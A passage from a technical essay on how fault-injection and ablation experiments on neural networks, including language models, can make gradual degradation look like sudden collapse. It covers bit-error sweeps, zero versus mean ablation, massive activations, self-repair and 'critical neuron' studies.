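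Widely spaced damage levels can also make a gradual decline look like a sudden drop. If accuracy falls in a straight line from 70% to 25% as the removed fraction rises from 20% to 38%, a researcher who tests only at 0%, 20%, 40% and 60% will record 70%, 70%, 25% and 25%. The researcher can check for this by testing halfway between the two levels on either side of the drop, then repeating. Five rounds narrow a gap of 20 percentage points to 0.6, and accuracy in this example falls by only 1.6 points over that distance. But each new level needs enough runs. Reliably distinguishing a failure rate of 50% from one of 60% takes nearly 400 runs at each level.

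### Software faults and hardware faults

Researchers can inject a fault into a detailed simulation of a processor, or directly into the data a program is using. The second method is much faster. *GPU Reliability Assessment* (Yang, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on graphics processors (GPUs), and the hardware-level experiments took 1,258 machine days while the software-level ones took 10.

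However, the two methods inject different faults. Software injection changes data that the program is about to use, whereas many hardware faults strike idle bits or results that the processor discards. Hardware faults can also corrupt finished output while it waits in a cache, which software injection can't reach.

Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos found that these differences can reverse a comparison. They compared ten test programs in pairs, and in 13 of the 45 pairs the program that looked safer under the higher-level methods was more vulnerable in the full hardware simulation. A software protection technique appeared to reduce vulnerability by a factor of up to 3.8, but in the hardware simulation some protected programs were up to 30% more vulnerable than without it. On GPUs, Yang and colleagues found opposite rankings for 23 of 55 pairs.

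Ten faults on a degradation curve may represent very different amounts of damage, depending on the type of fault. If software faults are 25 times as likely to cause a failure as hardware faults, ten of them do about as much harm as 250 hardware faults. If that ratio were the same for every program, it would only shift the curve. Because it differs between programs, the choice of method can also change which of two systems seems to collapse first.

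The position of the faults matters even when their number is the same. Soyturk, Parasyris and colleagues (2019), in *Hardware Versus Software Fault Injection of Modern Undervolted SRAMs*, used records of faulty bits in real memory chips that ran below their normal voltage to save energy. For each record they made a second one with the same number of faults in random positions, then simulated six programs with both. In three of the six, crash rates were 11% to 24% higher with random positions. Faults in the real chips cluster, mostly at higher addresses, while these three programs keep their pointers (stored memory addresses that usually crash the program if corrupted) at lower ones. As the number of faults rose, the share of correct outputs followed the same trend with both kinds of fault, but crashes increased faster with random positions, so a plot of crashes would be steeper with random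 faults than with those of a real chip.

More faults don't always increase the type of failure that a researcher counts. In *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Single and Multiple Bit-Flip Errors*, Sangchoolie, Pattabiraman and Karlsson (2020) flipped between 1 and 30 bits in 15 programs, across 27 million experiments, and measured silent data corruption. Only about 2% of the multi-flip campaigns produced over 5 percentage points more silent corruption than the corresponding single-flip campaign. The share of silent corruption generally fell as the number of flips rose, because extra flips tended to crash the program, and crashes don't count as silent corruption. A curve of silent corruption can therefore fall while the program gets worse.

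The result also depended on when the bits were flipped. When Sangchoolie and colleagues flipped bits just before an instruction read them, a single flip gave the highest rate of silent corruption, or came within about a percentage point of it, in 13 of the 15 programs. When they flipped bits just after an instruction wrote them, this held for only about half the programs, and in one program several flips gave a rate 17 percentage points higher than a single flip did.

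Studies of language models also differ in the faults they inject. *ReaLM* (2025) covers only errors during computation, on the grounds that error correction protects the memory, and it flips only the higher bits of each number. Huang and colleagues also flip bits in stored weights, because not all GPUs protect their memory fully. In *RangeGuard*, Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) argue that faults affecting many bits at once are no longer rare. They cite a 54-day training run on 16,384 GPUs that was interrupted 72 times by memory errors the hardware could not correct.

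### Bit-error sweeps

In a bit-error sweep, researchers flip each bit of a model with the same small probability, the bit error rate, and repeat the test at higher rates. The damage depends strongly on which bits flip. Many models store their weights in the 16-bit format bfloat16, which has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set the number's scale, and seven fraction bits that set its precise value within that scale. Flipping a fraction bit changes a number by at most half its size, but flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

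Ko and colleagues ran such a sweep on the image classifier ResNet-50 and two of Meta's Llama models, with 100 runs at each error rate. ResNet-50 was essentially unharmed up to a rate of 10⁻⁹, but most of its runs had near-zero accuracy by 10⁻⁷. Llama-3.1-8B was getting worse at 10⁻¹⁰ and had fallen to chance in every run by 10⁻⁹. They conclude that language models can be much more fragile than image classifiers, probably because transformers amplify corrupted values and pass them from layer to layer.

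A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that a model with more weights receives more flips at a given error rate. ResNet-50 has about 26 million weights, Llama-3.2-1B about 1.2 billion and Llama-3.1-8B about 8 billion. The table gives the probability that a run flips the highest exponent bit of at least one weight.

| Bit error rate | ResNet-50 | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
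| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.3% | 12% | 55% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3% | 71% | over 99.9% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 92% | 100% | 100% |

If one such flip always ruined a model, these would also be the shares of ruined runs, and they fit the results well. At 10⁻⁸, most ResNet-50 runs stayed reasonably accurate while some collapsed. Some runs of Llama-3.2-1B collapsed at 10⁻¹⁰ and most at 10⁻⁹. The fit is probably partly luck, because the calculation ignores flips in the activations, which Ko and colleagues also injected, and assumes that every flip of the highest exponent bit ruins the model. Still, the calculation suggests that model size alone could explain most of the difference. A fairer comparison would give each model the same expected number of flips.

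These drops also look like thresholds partly because the fault rate is plotted on a logarithmic axis. On that axis, the survival curve for a network with many indispensable parts, exp(−qK), stays nearly flat for a long stretch and then drops in an S shape. Survival falls from 90% to 10% as the fault rate rises 22-fold. If the measured rates are spaced tenfold apart, only one or two can land in that range, so the drop looks almost vertical.

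In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) sorted the corrupted answers of language models by type, at error rates from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴ with ten trials per setting. On mathematics problems, the mix of types changed gradually. On programming tasks, logical errors dominated up to an error rate of 10⁻⁹, beyond which strings of meaningless tokens abruptly made up 100% of the corrupted answers. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to the strict rules of program code.

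Part of this abruptness may come from plotting shares instead of counts. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 answers contain logical errors at every error rate, while the number of meaningless answers grows in proportion to the rate, from 2 to 20 to 200. The meaningless share of all corrupted answers then rises from 9% to 50% to 91%, which looks sudden even though the growth is proportional. The change that Wen and colleagues report is sharper than this, so proportional growth can't explain all of it. Reporting absolute counts and testing several error rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ would show how sudden the change is.

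Their comparison of model components has the same weakness as their comparison of models. They describe the attention and feed-forward parts as the most sensitive and the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, as fairly robust. But the feed-forward parts typically hold more than 60% of the weights, so they receive more flips at the same flip rate. The embedding table has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and the model never reads most of those rows when it answers a particular question.

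Whether a drop at an error rate of 10⁻⁹ matters to an operator depends on the hardware. Wen and colleagues give typical error rates of 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ for error-corrected memory in data centres, 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸ for on-chip memory at normal voltage, and 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ for systems exposed to radiation.

### Sudden against size, smooth against perplexity

The quantity on the horizontal axis matters as well as its scale. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) studied outlier features, which are a few positions in a transformer's lists of numbers that hold unusually large values and make it harder to store the model's numbers in 8 bits. When they plotted the outliers against model size, the share of layers affected jumped from 65% to 100% between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, and the share of token positions affected rose from 35% to 75%. They called this a phase shift.

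Dettmers and colleagues then plotted the same models against perplexity. The outliers now increased smoothly, roughly exponentially as perplexity fell, and the researchers concluded that the outliers had not emerged suddenly.

The two plots can differ this much because models of nearly the same size can have considerably different perplexities. The models came from several developers, who had trained them on different data with different software. When two such models are plotted by size, they sit next to each other, and any difference between them looks like a jump. Plotting them by perplexity places them further apart, so the same difference looks like a slope.

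Because perplexity is itself an outcome of training, it could change suddenly at the same model size as the outliers. Plotting one against the other would then show a gap on both axes, with no models in between, rather than a steep line. A smooth curve without a large gap is therefore fairly good evidence against a jump, although a comparison of about ten models can't exclude a small one. A better test would be to train a series of models that differ only in size, with several between 6 and 7 billion parameters.

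The number of units removed from a damaged network is the equivalent of model size. It is easy to control, but it is a poor measure of how much those units contributed to the network's performance.

### Random and ranked removal

*Error and Attack Tolerance of Complex Networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two ways of damaging networks of linked points. It simulated errors by removing points at random, and attacks by removing the most connected points first. It tested two kinds of network with 10,000 points each. In one, all points had roughly the same number of links. In the other, called scale-free, most points had few links and a handful of hubs had very many.

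In the network whose points had similar numbers of links, the order of removal made little difference to the average distance between points. In the scale-free network, losing 5% of the points at random left the average distance almost unchanged, while losing the 5% with the most links doubled it. The scale-free network broke into fragments after losing about 18% of its points when the most linked were removed first, whereas random removal shrank its largest cluster only slowly.

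The network really does break into pieces under attack, so the fragmentation is not an artefact. But an operator can't use a curve from ranked removal to predict what random faults will do, and a flat curve from random removal doesn't show that the network is safe. A network with a million neurons has about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ possible sets of three, so if only one of those sets is fatal, random trials will almost never find it.

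In transformers, too, some features matter far more than others. When Dettmers and colleagues zeroed up to seven outlier features, perplexity rose by 600% to 1,000%. Zeroing the same number of random features raised it by about 0.1%.

Ranking can also produce a plateau and a sharp drop without any collective effect. In the following example, a score is the sum of contributions from 100 neurons. The most important neuron contributes twice as much as the second, three times as much as the third, and so on. The table shows the share of the score that remains.

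| Neurons removed | Most important first | Random order (average) | Least important first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 90% | 98% |
| 50 | 13% | 50% | 87% |
| 90 | 2% | 10% | 56% |
| 99 | 0.2% | 1% | 19% |

When each neuron contributes a fixed amount to performance, whatever else is missing, removing the most important neurons first gives a steep early fall. Removing the least important first, as pruning methods aim to do, gives a long plateau and then a steep drop. Removing neurons in random order gives a straight line. If the horizontal axis showed the share of the total contribution removed instead of the number of neurons, all three curves would be the same straight line.

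Searching for harmful removals adds another bias. Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 sets of neurons and tests each on a different random sample of 100 questions. If the model's true accuracy is 70% and no removal lowers it, the worst set will still appear to lower accuracy by about 15 percentage points by chance. The researcher should test the chosen set again on new questions before plotting it.

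### When the average hides the jumps

Random removal has the opposite weakness, because averaging over many runs can smooth away real jumps, as it did in Zhao's addition experiment. Suppose a network keeps its full score until it reaches a breaking point, then drops to chance at once. The breaking point varies with the order of removal and is normally distributed, with a mean of 30% of neurons removed and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The share of runs still at full score then falls from 90% to 10% between 23.6% and 36.4% removed. The average score declines smoothly over this range, even though each run is always either at full score or at chance.

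The ResNet-50 runs at an error rate of 10⁻⁸ in the sweep by Ko and colleagues split in a similar way. If 77 of 100 runs scored 75% and the other 23 scored zero, the average would be 58%, a score that no run had. Ko and colleagues avoided this problem by plotting the spread of results at each error rate.

In ablation studies, it helps to remove neurons one after another in a fixed random order and keep the whole curve for that order. If researchers instead draw a new random set of neurons at each level of damage, they can't connect the runs into individual curves. They can still see whether the results at one level form two groups, but not how abruptly a single network passes from one group to the other.

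Fixed orders also help to explain a jump, because researchers can record which neuron's removal triggered it in each order and how many neurons were already gone. If the same few neurons trigger the jump in most orders, those neurons are indispensable, and the jump comes early or late depending on when they are removed. If a different neuron triggers the jump each time, but always after about the same amount of damage, the network is behaving more like a voting system that has lost its majority.

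## Sharp drops created by what replaces a removed unit

An experimenter who removes a neuron must replace its activation with some number, because the next layer still takes that activation as input. An ablation study therefore measures both the loss of the neuron and the effect of the replacement value. If that value is badly chosen, the network's performance can drop sharply even though it hardly depended on what the neuron computed.

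### Four kinds of replacement

Researchers mainly use four replacements, which answer different questions.

| Method | Value put in the unit's place | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | What happens if the unit falls silent? |
| Mean ablation | The unit's average over many inputs | What happens if the unit stays at its usual level but stops responding to the input? |
| Resample ablation | The unit's value on another, randomly chosen input | What happens if the unit responds to the wrong input? |
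| Optimal ablation | The constant that does the least harm | How well can the rest of the network do without the unit's information? |

Suppose a unit's activation averages 10 and varies between inputs with a standard deviation of 1, and the network's error is the square of the difference between the correct activation and its replacement. Replacing the activation with its mean gives an average error of 1, a resampled value gives 2, and zero gives 101. The mean is the best constant replacement, so losing the unit's information accounts for 1 point of error. The other 100 points under zero ablation come from moving the unit far from its usual level.

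The mean can also be an abnormal value. If a unit outputs only +1 or −1 and its mean is zero, it never outputs its mean in normal operation. A resampled value is always normal for the unit itself, but it may contradict what other units have computed from the actual input.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage caused by replacing a unit. Deletion removes the unit's information about the current input. Spoofing inserts false information, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of values that never occurred in training. In all four methods, the replacement does not depend on the current input, so all four delete the same information, and any difference between their results comes from spoofing.

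Optimal ablation replaces a unit with the constant that minimises loss, and gives the lowest loss of any method whose replacement value doesn't depend on the input. Drawing the value at random can't do better, because the expected loss is then an average of the losses of the possible constants. Some spoofing may remain, because every possible value may give later layers false information.

### How zeros can create a threshold

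Replacing contributions with zeros can push a later neuron out of its working range. Suppose a neuron adds up contributions from 100 earlier neurons, subtracts 30, and passes on the result only if it is positive. The contributions are independent, each with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the result averages 20. Each contribution set to zero lowers this average by 0.5, while replacing a contribution with its mean leaves the average unchanged.

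| Earlier neurons replaced | Inputs on which the later neuron is active, with zeros | The same, with means | Variation in the total that remains, with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | almost 100% | 80% |
| 30 | 88% | almost 100% | 70% |
| 40 | 50% | almost 100% | 60% |
| 50 | 8% | almost 100% | 50% |

When removed inputs are replaced with their means, the later neuron loses information steadily but keeps working. When they are set to zero, it holds steady until about 40% are removed, then falls silent. If it had 10,000 inputs and subtracted 3,000, the fall from 90% to 10% would cover about 2 percentage points instead of 20. The drop therefore passes the narrowing test for a real threshold, because inputs set to zero act like missing votes. But the threshold exists only when removed inputs are set to zero, so it doesn't show that the network needs the information from 60% of them. In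 trained networks, the effect should be weaker than in this example because contributions have both signs and the shifts partly cancel.

Zeros can also do damage through normalisation. Before each attention or feed-forward part, most transformers rescale the running list of numbers attached to a token. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give the formula for a common version, RMSNorm:

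RMSNorm(z)ᵢ = gᵢ × zᵢ / √((z₁² + … + z_d²)/d)

where d is the length of the list z and gᵢ is a factor fixed during training. The denominator depends on every entry, so changing one entry rescales all the others.

A list of 4,096 numbers has one entry of 2,600, and the others all have a size of 0.2. The table shows the list after normalisation, with every gᵢ set to 1, as an experimenter shrinks the large entry.

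| Large entry before normalisation | Large entry after | Other entries after |
|---|---|---|
| 2,600 | 64.0 | 0.005 |
| 260 | 63.9 | 0.05 |
| 26 | 57.4 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Setting the large entry to zero makes all the others about 200 times as large after normalisation, whereas zeroing one of the small entries has no noticeable effect. If the experimenter lowered the large entry from 2,600 to zero in ten equal steps, it would dominate the normalised list until the last step. A smooth formula can therefore produce a plateau and then a sudden change when only one number varies.

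### Massive activations

Real models contain entries of this size. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call an activation massive if its size is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four among the roughly 40,000 activations for a short text. These sat on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. They appeared abruptly after the second layer and stayed almost constant until layer 30. The largest averaged 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of only 141. (They are not the outlier features that Dettmers and colleagues zeroed, which occupy different positions in the list.)

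Sun and colleagues overwrote the massive activations once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the model continue as normal. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question sets.

| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% |
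| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to their means | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Guessing would give about 40% on these question sets, so the models with their massive activations set to zero had no measurable ability left. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. The models evidently depend on massive activations being large, but hardly on the small differences in their values between inputs.

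Sun and colleagues attribute this to how attention works. Attention gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. After the massive activations appear, most of the weight goes to the few tokens that carry them. These tokens contribute nearly the same numbers every time, so the model is in effect using them to add a constant. When the researchers trained a small GPT-2 model with such a constant built into its attention, it performed equally well and developed no massive activations. The vulnerability to zeros therefore depends on the model's design, and a model can perform just as well without it.

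*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on many more models. Replacing the massive activations with their means was again almost harmless, but the effect of replacing them with zeros varied enormously between models. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for six of the models.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to the mean |
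|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Mistral-7B did much worse than uniform guessing when zeros replaced the removed units. Missing information alone would not explain this, so the zeros must have led the model to make confident, wrong predictions.

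Falcon-2-11B and Phi-4 also have massive activations but perform almost as well without them, so the normalisation example can't be the whole explanation. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would collapse. Zeros tended, though only weakly, to do the most harm in models where massive activations rise within a few layers and then stay constant, as in LLaMA2-7B. In Falcon-2-11B they build up in several steps, so later layers may partly restore what the experimenter removed, but nobody has tested this.

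Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single number in the input to one feed-forward part controls massive activations, which appear when this number is large enough or, in some models, small enough. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces them to one layer and finds that the affected token's vector then stays much the same across layers and inputs. Relaxing this consistency improved performance on several tasks, so the model's usual, nearly constant vector works but may not be the best one.

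### One network, different conclusions

The choice of replacement also matters for ordinary units. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They replaced one attention head or feed-forward block at a time and measured how far the predictions moved from those of the intact model. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage under the three older methods therefore came from the replacement rather than from the missing information.

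The methods also rank the components differently. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from the same sentence with different names and so changes little else. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling, and 0.91 for optimal ablation. If researchers remove components in order of importance, the choice of replacement can therefore affect both the order and the damage from each removal.

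When Li and Janson replaced all but 1,000 connections between components, the loss under optimal ablation was 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. The advantage grew as they replaced more connections. A degradation curve drawn with means or resampled values would therefore exaggerate the effect of heavy damage more than that of light damage. However, optimal ablation has an advantage because the researchers fit its constants to the task, and fitting hundreds of constants begins to resemble a small amount of retraining.

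Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found a similar problem with activation patching, which restores components instead of removing them. Researchers corrupt the input, then restore the original activations of one component at a time to see which brings back the right answer. In prompts about the Eiffel Tower, for example, Zhang and Nanda either added random noise to the numbers that represent the name or replaced the name with "the Colosseum". With noise, GPT-2 XL appeared to process such facts mainly around layer 16, where restoring activations had the most effect. This peak was two to five times as high as with swapped names, where it hardly stood out.

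Zhang and Nanda also examined attention heads in GPT-2 small that copy a name to the end of a sentence. These heads normally give 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. After a swap, the heads attended to the other name in the same way, but after noise they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. The noise had disrupted the copying mechanism as well as hiding the information. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and in some arithmetic tasks the swap gave the sharper peak. They extend the concern to any ablation that gives later layers abnormal inputs.

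### Self-repair

Ablation can also understate a unit's importance, because later components may compensate for its loss. McGrath and colleagues studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They measured how much each layer directly added to the logit of the model's preferred token, then replaced the layer's output with values from other prompts and measured how far the logit fell.

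McGrath and colleagues expected the fall to be at least as large as the layer's direct contribution, since removing a layer should also disturb later ones. For most layers, it was smaller. After they replaced the output of attention layer 18, for instance, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together offset about 70% of the loss. They named the first response the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Their model had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training, so dropout can't be the cause.

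Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models from several families compensate on ordinary text when a single attention head is removed. The compensation was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens it restored almost nothing, while on others the model did better without the head.

Part of this apparent repair is a side effect of normalisation. Removing a head usually shrinks the final list of numbers, so the normalisation step divides by a smaller number and enlarges what the other components have contributed. Rushing and Nanda write the change in the correct token's logit as

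Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct contribution. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the divisor shrinks so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but they treat this figure as rough. They advise against zero ablation because it changes the overall size of the list most.

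*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why compensation may not involve a backup. In five of the seven model families examined, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer added, even in an undamaged network. This correction grows roughly in proportion to the previous layer's contribution. If an experimenter removes a contribution of 1 that the next layer would have reduced by 0.2, the net loss is only 0.8. The 0.2 difference looks like repair, although no other component has taken over the work.

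### When compensation runs out

Self-repair can produce a plateau and then a fall when it relies on backups, because the degradation curve bends if they run out. A correction that is always proportional to the damage makes the curve flatter without bending it.

Suppose a network has 100 units and, without backups, loses one point of performance for each unit removed. Backups restore 70% of the loss up to their capacity, which is 30 points in total when they are intact. Randomly removing a share of the units destroys the same share of that capacity. The table shows the points lost.

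| Units removed | No compensation | 70% restored without limit | 70% restored until the backups run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 20 | 20 | 6 | 6 |
| 30 | 30 | 9 | 9 |
| 40 | 40 | 12 | 22 |
| 50 | 50 | 15 | 35 |

After 30 removals, removing each further unit lowers performance by 1.3 points instead of 0.3, because the network loses both the unit and some of its remaining backup capacity. This bend is a real change in how the network responds to damage, so a continuous score would show it too. It would still have to pass the narrowing test to count as a phase transition. If the backups for different abilities run out at different levels of damage, the overall curve may have no clear bend.

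This explanation of a sudden collapse is plausible but untested. McGrath and colleagues removed one layer at a time, and Rushing and Nanda one head at a time, so neither study tested what happens when the backups are removed too. A direct test would remove a component and its suspected backup, first separately and then together. If each removal alone raises the loss by 0.1 nats but removing both raises it by 1 nat, one component was probably compensating for the other.

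Rushing and Nanda also report informally that some basic attention heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, do not seem to have backups. A network may therefore depend on a few indispensable parts for one function and have spare capacity for another.

Self-repair can also mislead researchers who prune the least important components first. If two heads can do the same job, removing only one does little harm, so both look unimportant. A method that ranks all heads once, before any pruning, may remove both early, and the network then loses the ability. Ranking the heads again after each removal would avoid this, because the second head looks important once the first is gone.

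### Zeros as a model of hardware faults

One objection to this criticism of zero ablation is that real faults don't replace a value with its average. A broken connection may deliver nothing, as in the noise model of Zlokapa and colleagues, and an engineer needs to know how the network then behaves. In that case, spoofing is part of the damage to be measured, and mean ablation would make the network look safer than it is.

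The objection is right about reliability, because a collapse when units are set to zero is a real failure of the damaged network, and changing the score will not remove it. The collapse is misleading only when a researcher concludes from it that the zeroed units held essential information or carried out an essential computation. To support that conclusion, the collapse should also occur when the units' outputs are replaced with means, resampled values or optimal constants. The same requirement applies to the masking of critical neurons by Qin and colleagues, who also used zeros.

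But for random bit flips in activations, inserting enormous values is a more realistic test than inserting zeros. In the bfloat16 format, the highest exponent bit is 1 for numbers of size 2 or more and 0 for smaller ones. Flipping it turns an activation of 2,600 into about 8 × 10⁻³⁶, which is effectively zero, but makes an ordinary activation enormous. The 40,000 activations in the LLaMA2-7B example would take up 640,000 bits in this format. Of the 640,000 possible single-bit flips, only four would each erase a massive activation, while nearly 40,000 would each create an enormous value.

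Abnormal values can also arise without any fault. Owen and colleagues describe how massive activations in Google's Gemma-3 models became infinite when they exceeded the largest number that float16, another 16-bit format, can hold.

The experiments with means also suggest a low-overhead protection against faults. Massive activations occur in a few known positions and hardly vary, so an operator could store their usual values and restore any that a fault has changed. Replacing all of them with their means lowered LLaMA2-7B's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, but neither Sun and colleagues nor Owen and colleagues tested this repair with injected hardware faults.

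## Collapse after removing a handful of neurons

Setting only three or four neurons to zero makes some language models stop working. Qin and colleagues call this collapse a phase transition. Reliability engineers have a simpler description, based on sets of components whose combined failure makes a system fail.

### Cut sets and single points of failure

A cut set is a set of components whose joint failure brings a system down. It is minimal if the system survives whenever only some of those components fail. A single point of failure is a minimal cut set with only one component.

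Suppose a water pump runs on mains electricity, with a generator as backup. The pump is a single point of failure, while the mains supply and the generator form a minimal cut set of two.

If the pump breaks, the flow of water drops abruptly from full to nothing. A power cut has the same effect if the generator is already broken, although losing either power source alone would have changed nothing. A phase transition becomes sharper as the system grows, but this drop would be no sharper if the system had three million components instead of three.

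Suppose a network has a single minimal cut set of four neurons and any number of other neurons. An experimenter who removes those four one by one sees little change until the fourth removal, when the network collapses. If the experimenter instead removes each neuron independently with probability q, the network survives with probability 1 − q⁴. Survival falls from 90% at q = 0.56 to 10% at q = 0.97, and this range stays the same however large the network is. The network therefore fails the narrowing test for a phase transition, even though it collapses abruptly when the experimenter removes those four neurons.

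### A search that stops at a tenfold rise

Qin and colleagues tested 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model a 30-token passage from Wikipedia, added random noise to the numbers that represent the tokens, and measured how much each neuron's activation changed, averaged over 100 repetitions. They then set the neurons to zero one after another, starting with the most sensitive, until the model's perplexity on the passage had risen at least tenfold. They call the neurons they had zeroed by that point "critical".

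The search removed between 3 and 45 neurons per model before the model collapsed. Most of these are outputs of the down-projection, the last step of a feed-forward block, which produces the values the block adds to the residual stream. They are mainly in the first and last layers.

The search stops only once perplexity has risen tenfold, so every model for which it finishes shows a large rise. If removing each neuron added 0.1 nats to the loss, perplexity would pass the tenfold mark at the 24th neuron, and the model would have 24 "critical" neurons without any abrupt change. To show that a collapse is abrupt, a study has to report the size of the last step.

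A check with other stopping rules gives some idea of that size. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B needed three neurons whether the rule was a 6.3-fold or a thousandfold rise, so the third neuron alone must have added at least 5 nats. In Gemma-7B, the third neuron added at least 44 nats. Qwen2.5-32B, by contrast, reached a tenfold rise after 45 neurons but not a hundredfold rise after 1,000, and the same reasoning shows only that the 45th neuron added at least 0.46 nats.

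The paper's abstract mentions a 72-billion-parameter model and a perplexity increase of up to 20 orders of magnitude in the same sentence, which makes them easy to mistake for one result. The increase of 20 orders of magnitude occurred in Gemma-7B, whose perplexity on Wikipedia text went from 9.98 to 6.25 × 10²¹, a rise of 48 nats. Qwen2.5-72B went from 10.23 to 22,400, a rise of 7.7 nats. (An appendix gives the intact model's perplexity as 6.48, which would make the rise 8.1 nats.)

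### Four neurons and their subsets

The study's most informative experiment covers two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with four critical neurons. Qin and colleagues zeroed every subset of the four and measured perplexity. The table converts their results into increases in loss, in nats, and gives the smallest and largest for each number of neurons zeroed.

| Neurons zeroed | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
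|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| Any two | 0.06 to 0.09 | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Any three | 0.24 to 0.33 | 0.13 to 0.81 |
| All four | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The jump remains after taking the logarithm of perplexity, so it is not an artefact of perplexity's exponential scale. In the 1B model, the four neurons behave like a minimal cut set for any failure threshold between 0.33 and 11.4 nats.

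The earlier removals do have some effect. In the 1B model, removing a second neuron more than triples the average damage, removing a third more than triples it again, and removing a fourth multiplies it by about 40. The decline before the collapse is easier to see in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. When Qin and colleagues asked it for the capital of France, the probability of "Paris" was 0.74 with one critical neuron zeroed, 0.46 with two and 0.000005 with three.

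They speak of a phase transition for two reasons. Models stay close to normal as the first neurons are removed and then collapse suddenly, and removing any one of the critical neurons does little harm, while removing them together does great harm. They infer from this that the neurons form a tightly coupled circuit, in which each depends on the others and the remaining ones can partly compensate for a loss.

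The subset results support compensation much better than mutual dependence. If each neuron needed the other three, losing one would disable the whole circuit, as in a series system. Instead, any one of the four is enough to prevent the collapse, as in a parallel system, which keeps working until its last component fails even if the components don't interact. Both reasons therefore apply equally to four backup generators, which don't have a phase transition.

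### Does the number grow with the model?

If the collapse were a phase transition at a critical fraction of neurons, larger models would have to lose more neurons before they collapsed. The Qwen2.5 family allows a rough test of this because it includes seven sizes.

| Qwen2.5 model | Critical neurons | Per 100 million neurons | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3 | 5.9 | 11.5 |
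| 1.5B | 11 | 10.2 | 3.5 |
| 3B | 5 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 7B | 10 | 4.3 | 9.2 |
| 14B | 4 | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| 32B | 45 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| 72B | 3 | 0.26 | 7.7 |

By Qin and colleagues' count, the largest model has about 23 times as many neurons as the smallest. If the critical fraction were the same in both, the largest would collapse after losing nearly 70 neurons, but it collapses after losing three. The fraction varies 39-fold across the family and shows no sign of approaching a constant value. The Llama 3 models are more regular, with 4, 4, 5 and 7 critical neurons from 1 to 70 billion parameters, but their critical fraction falls tenfold over that range. Neither family has a critical fraction that levels off above zero as the models grow.

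The counts are only upper limits on the size of the smallest set of neurons whose removal causes collapse. The search follows the ranking strictly, so if 40 harmless neurons rank above one that matters, all 40 count as critical. The 45 neurons counted for Qwen2.5-32B may include many harmless ones. The subset experiment would reveal them, but it covered only the two small Llama models.

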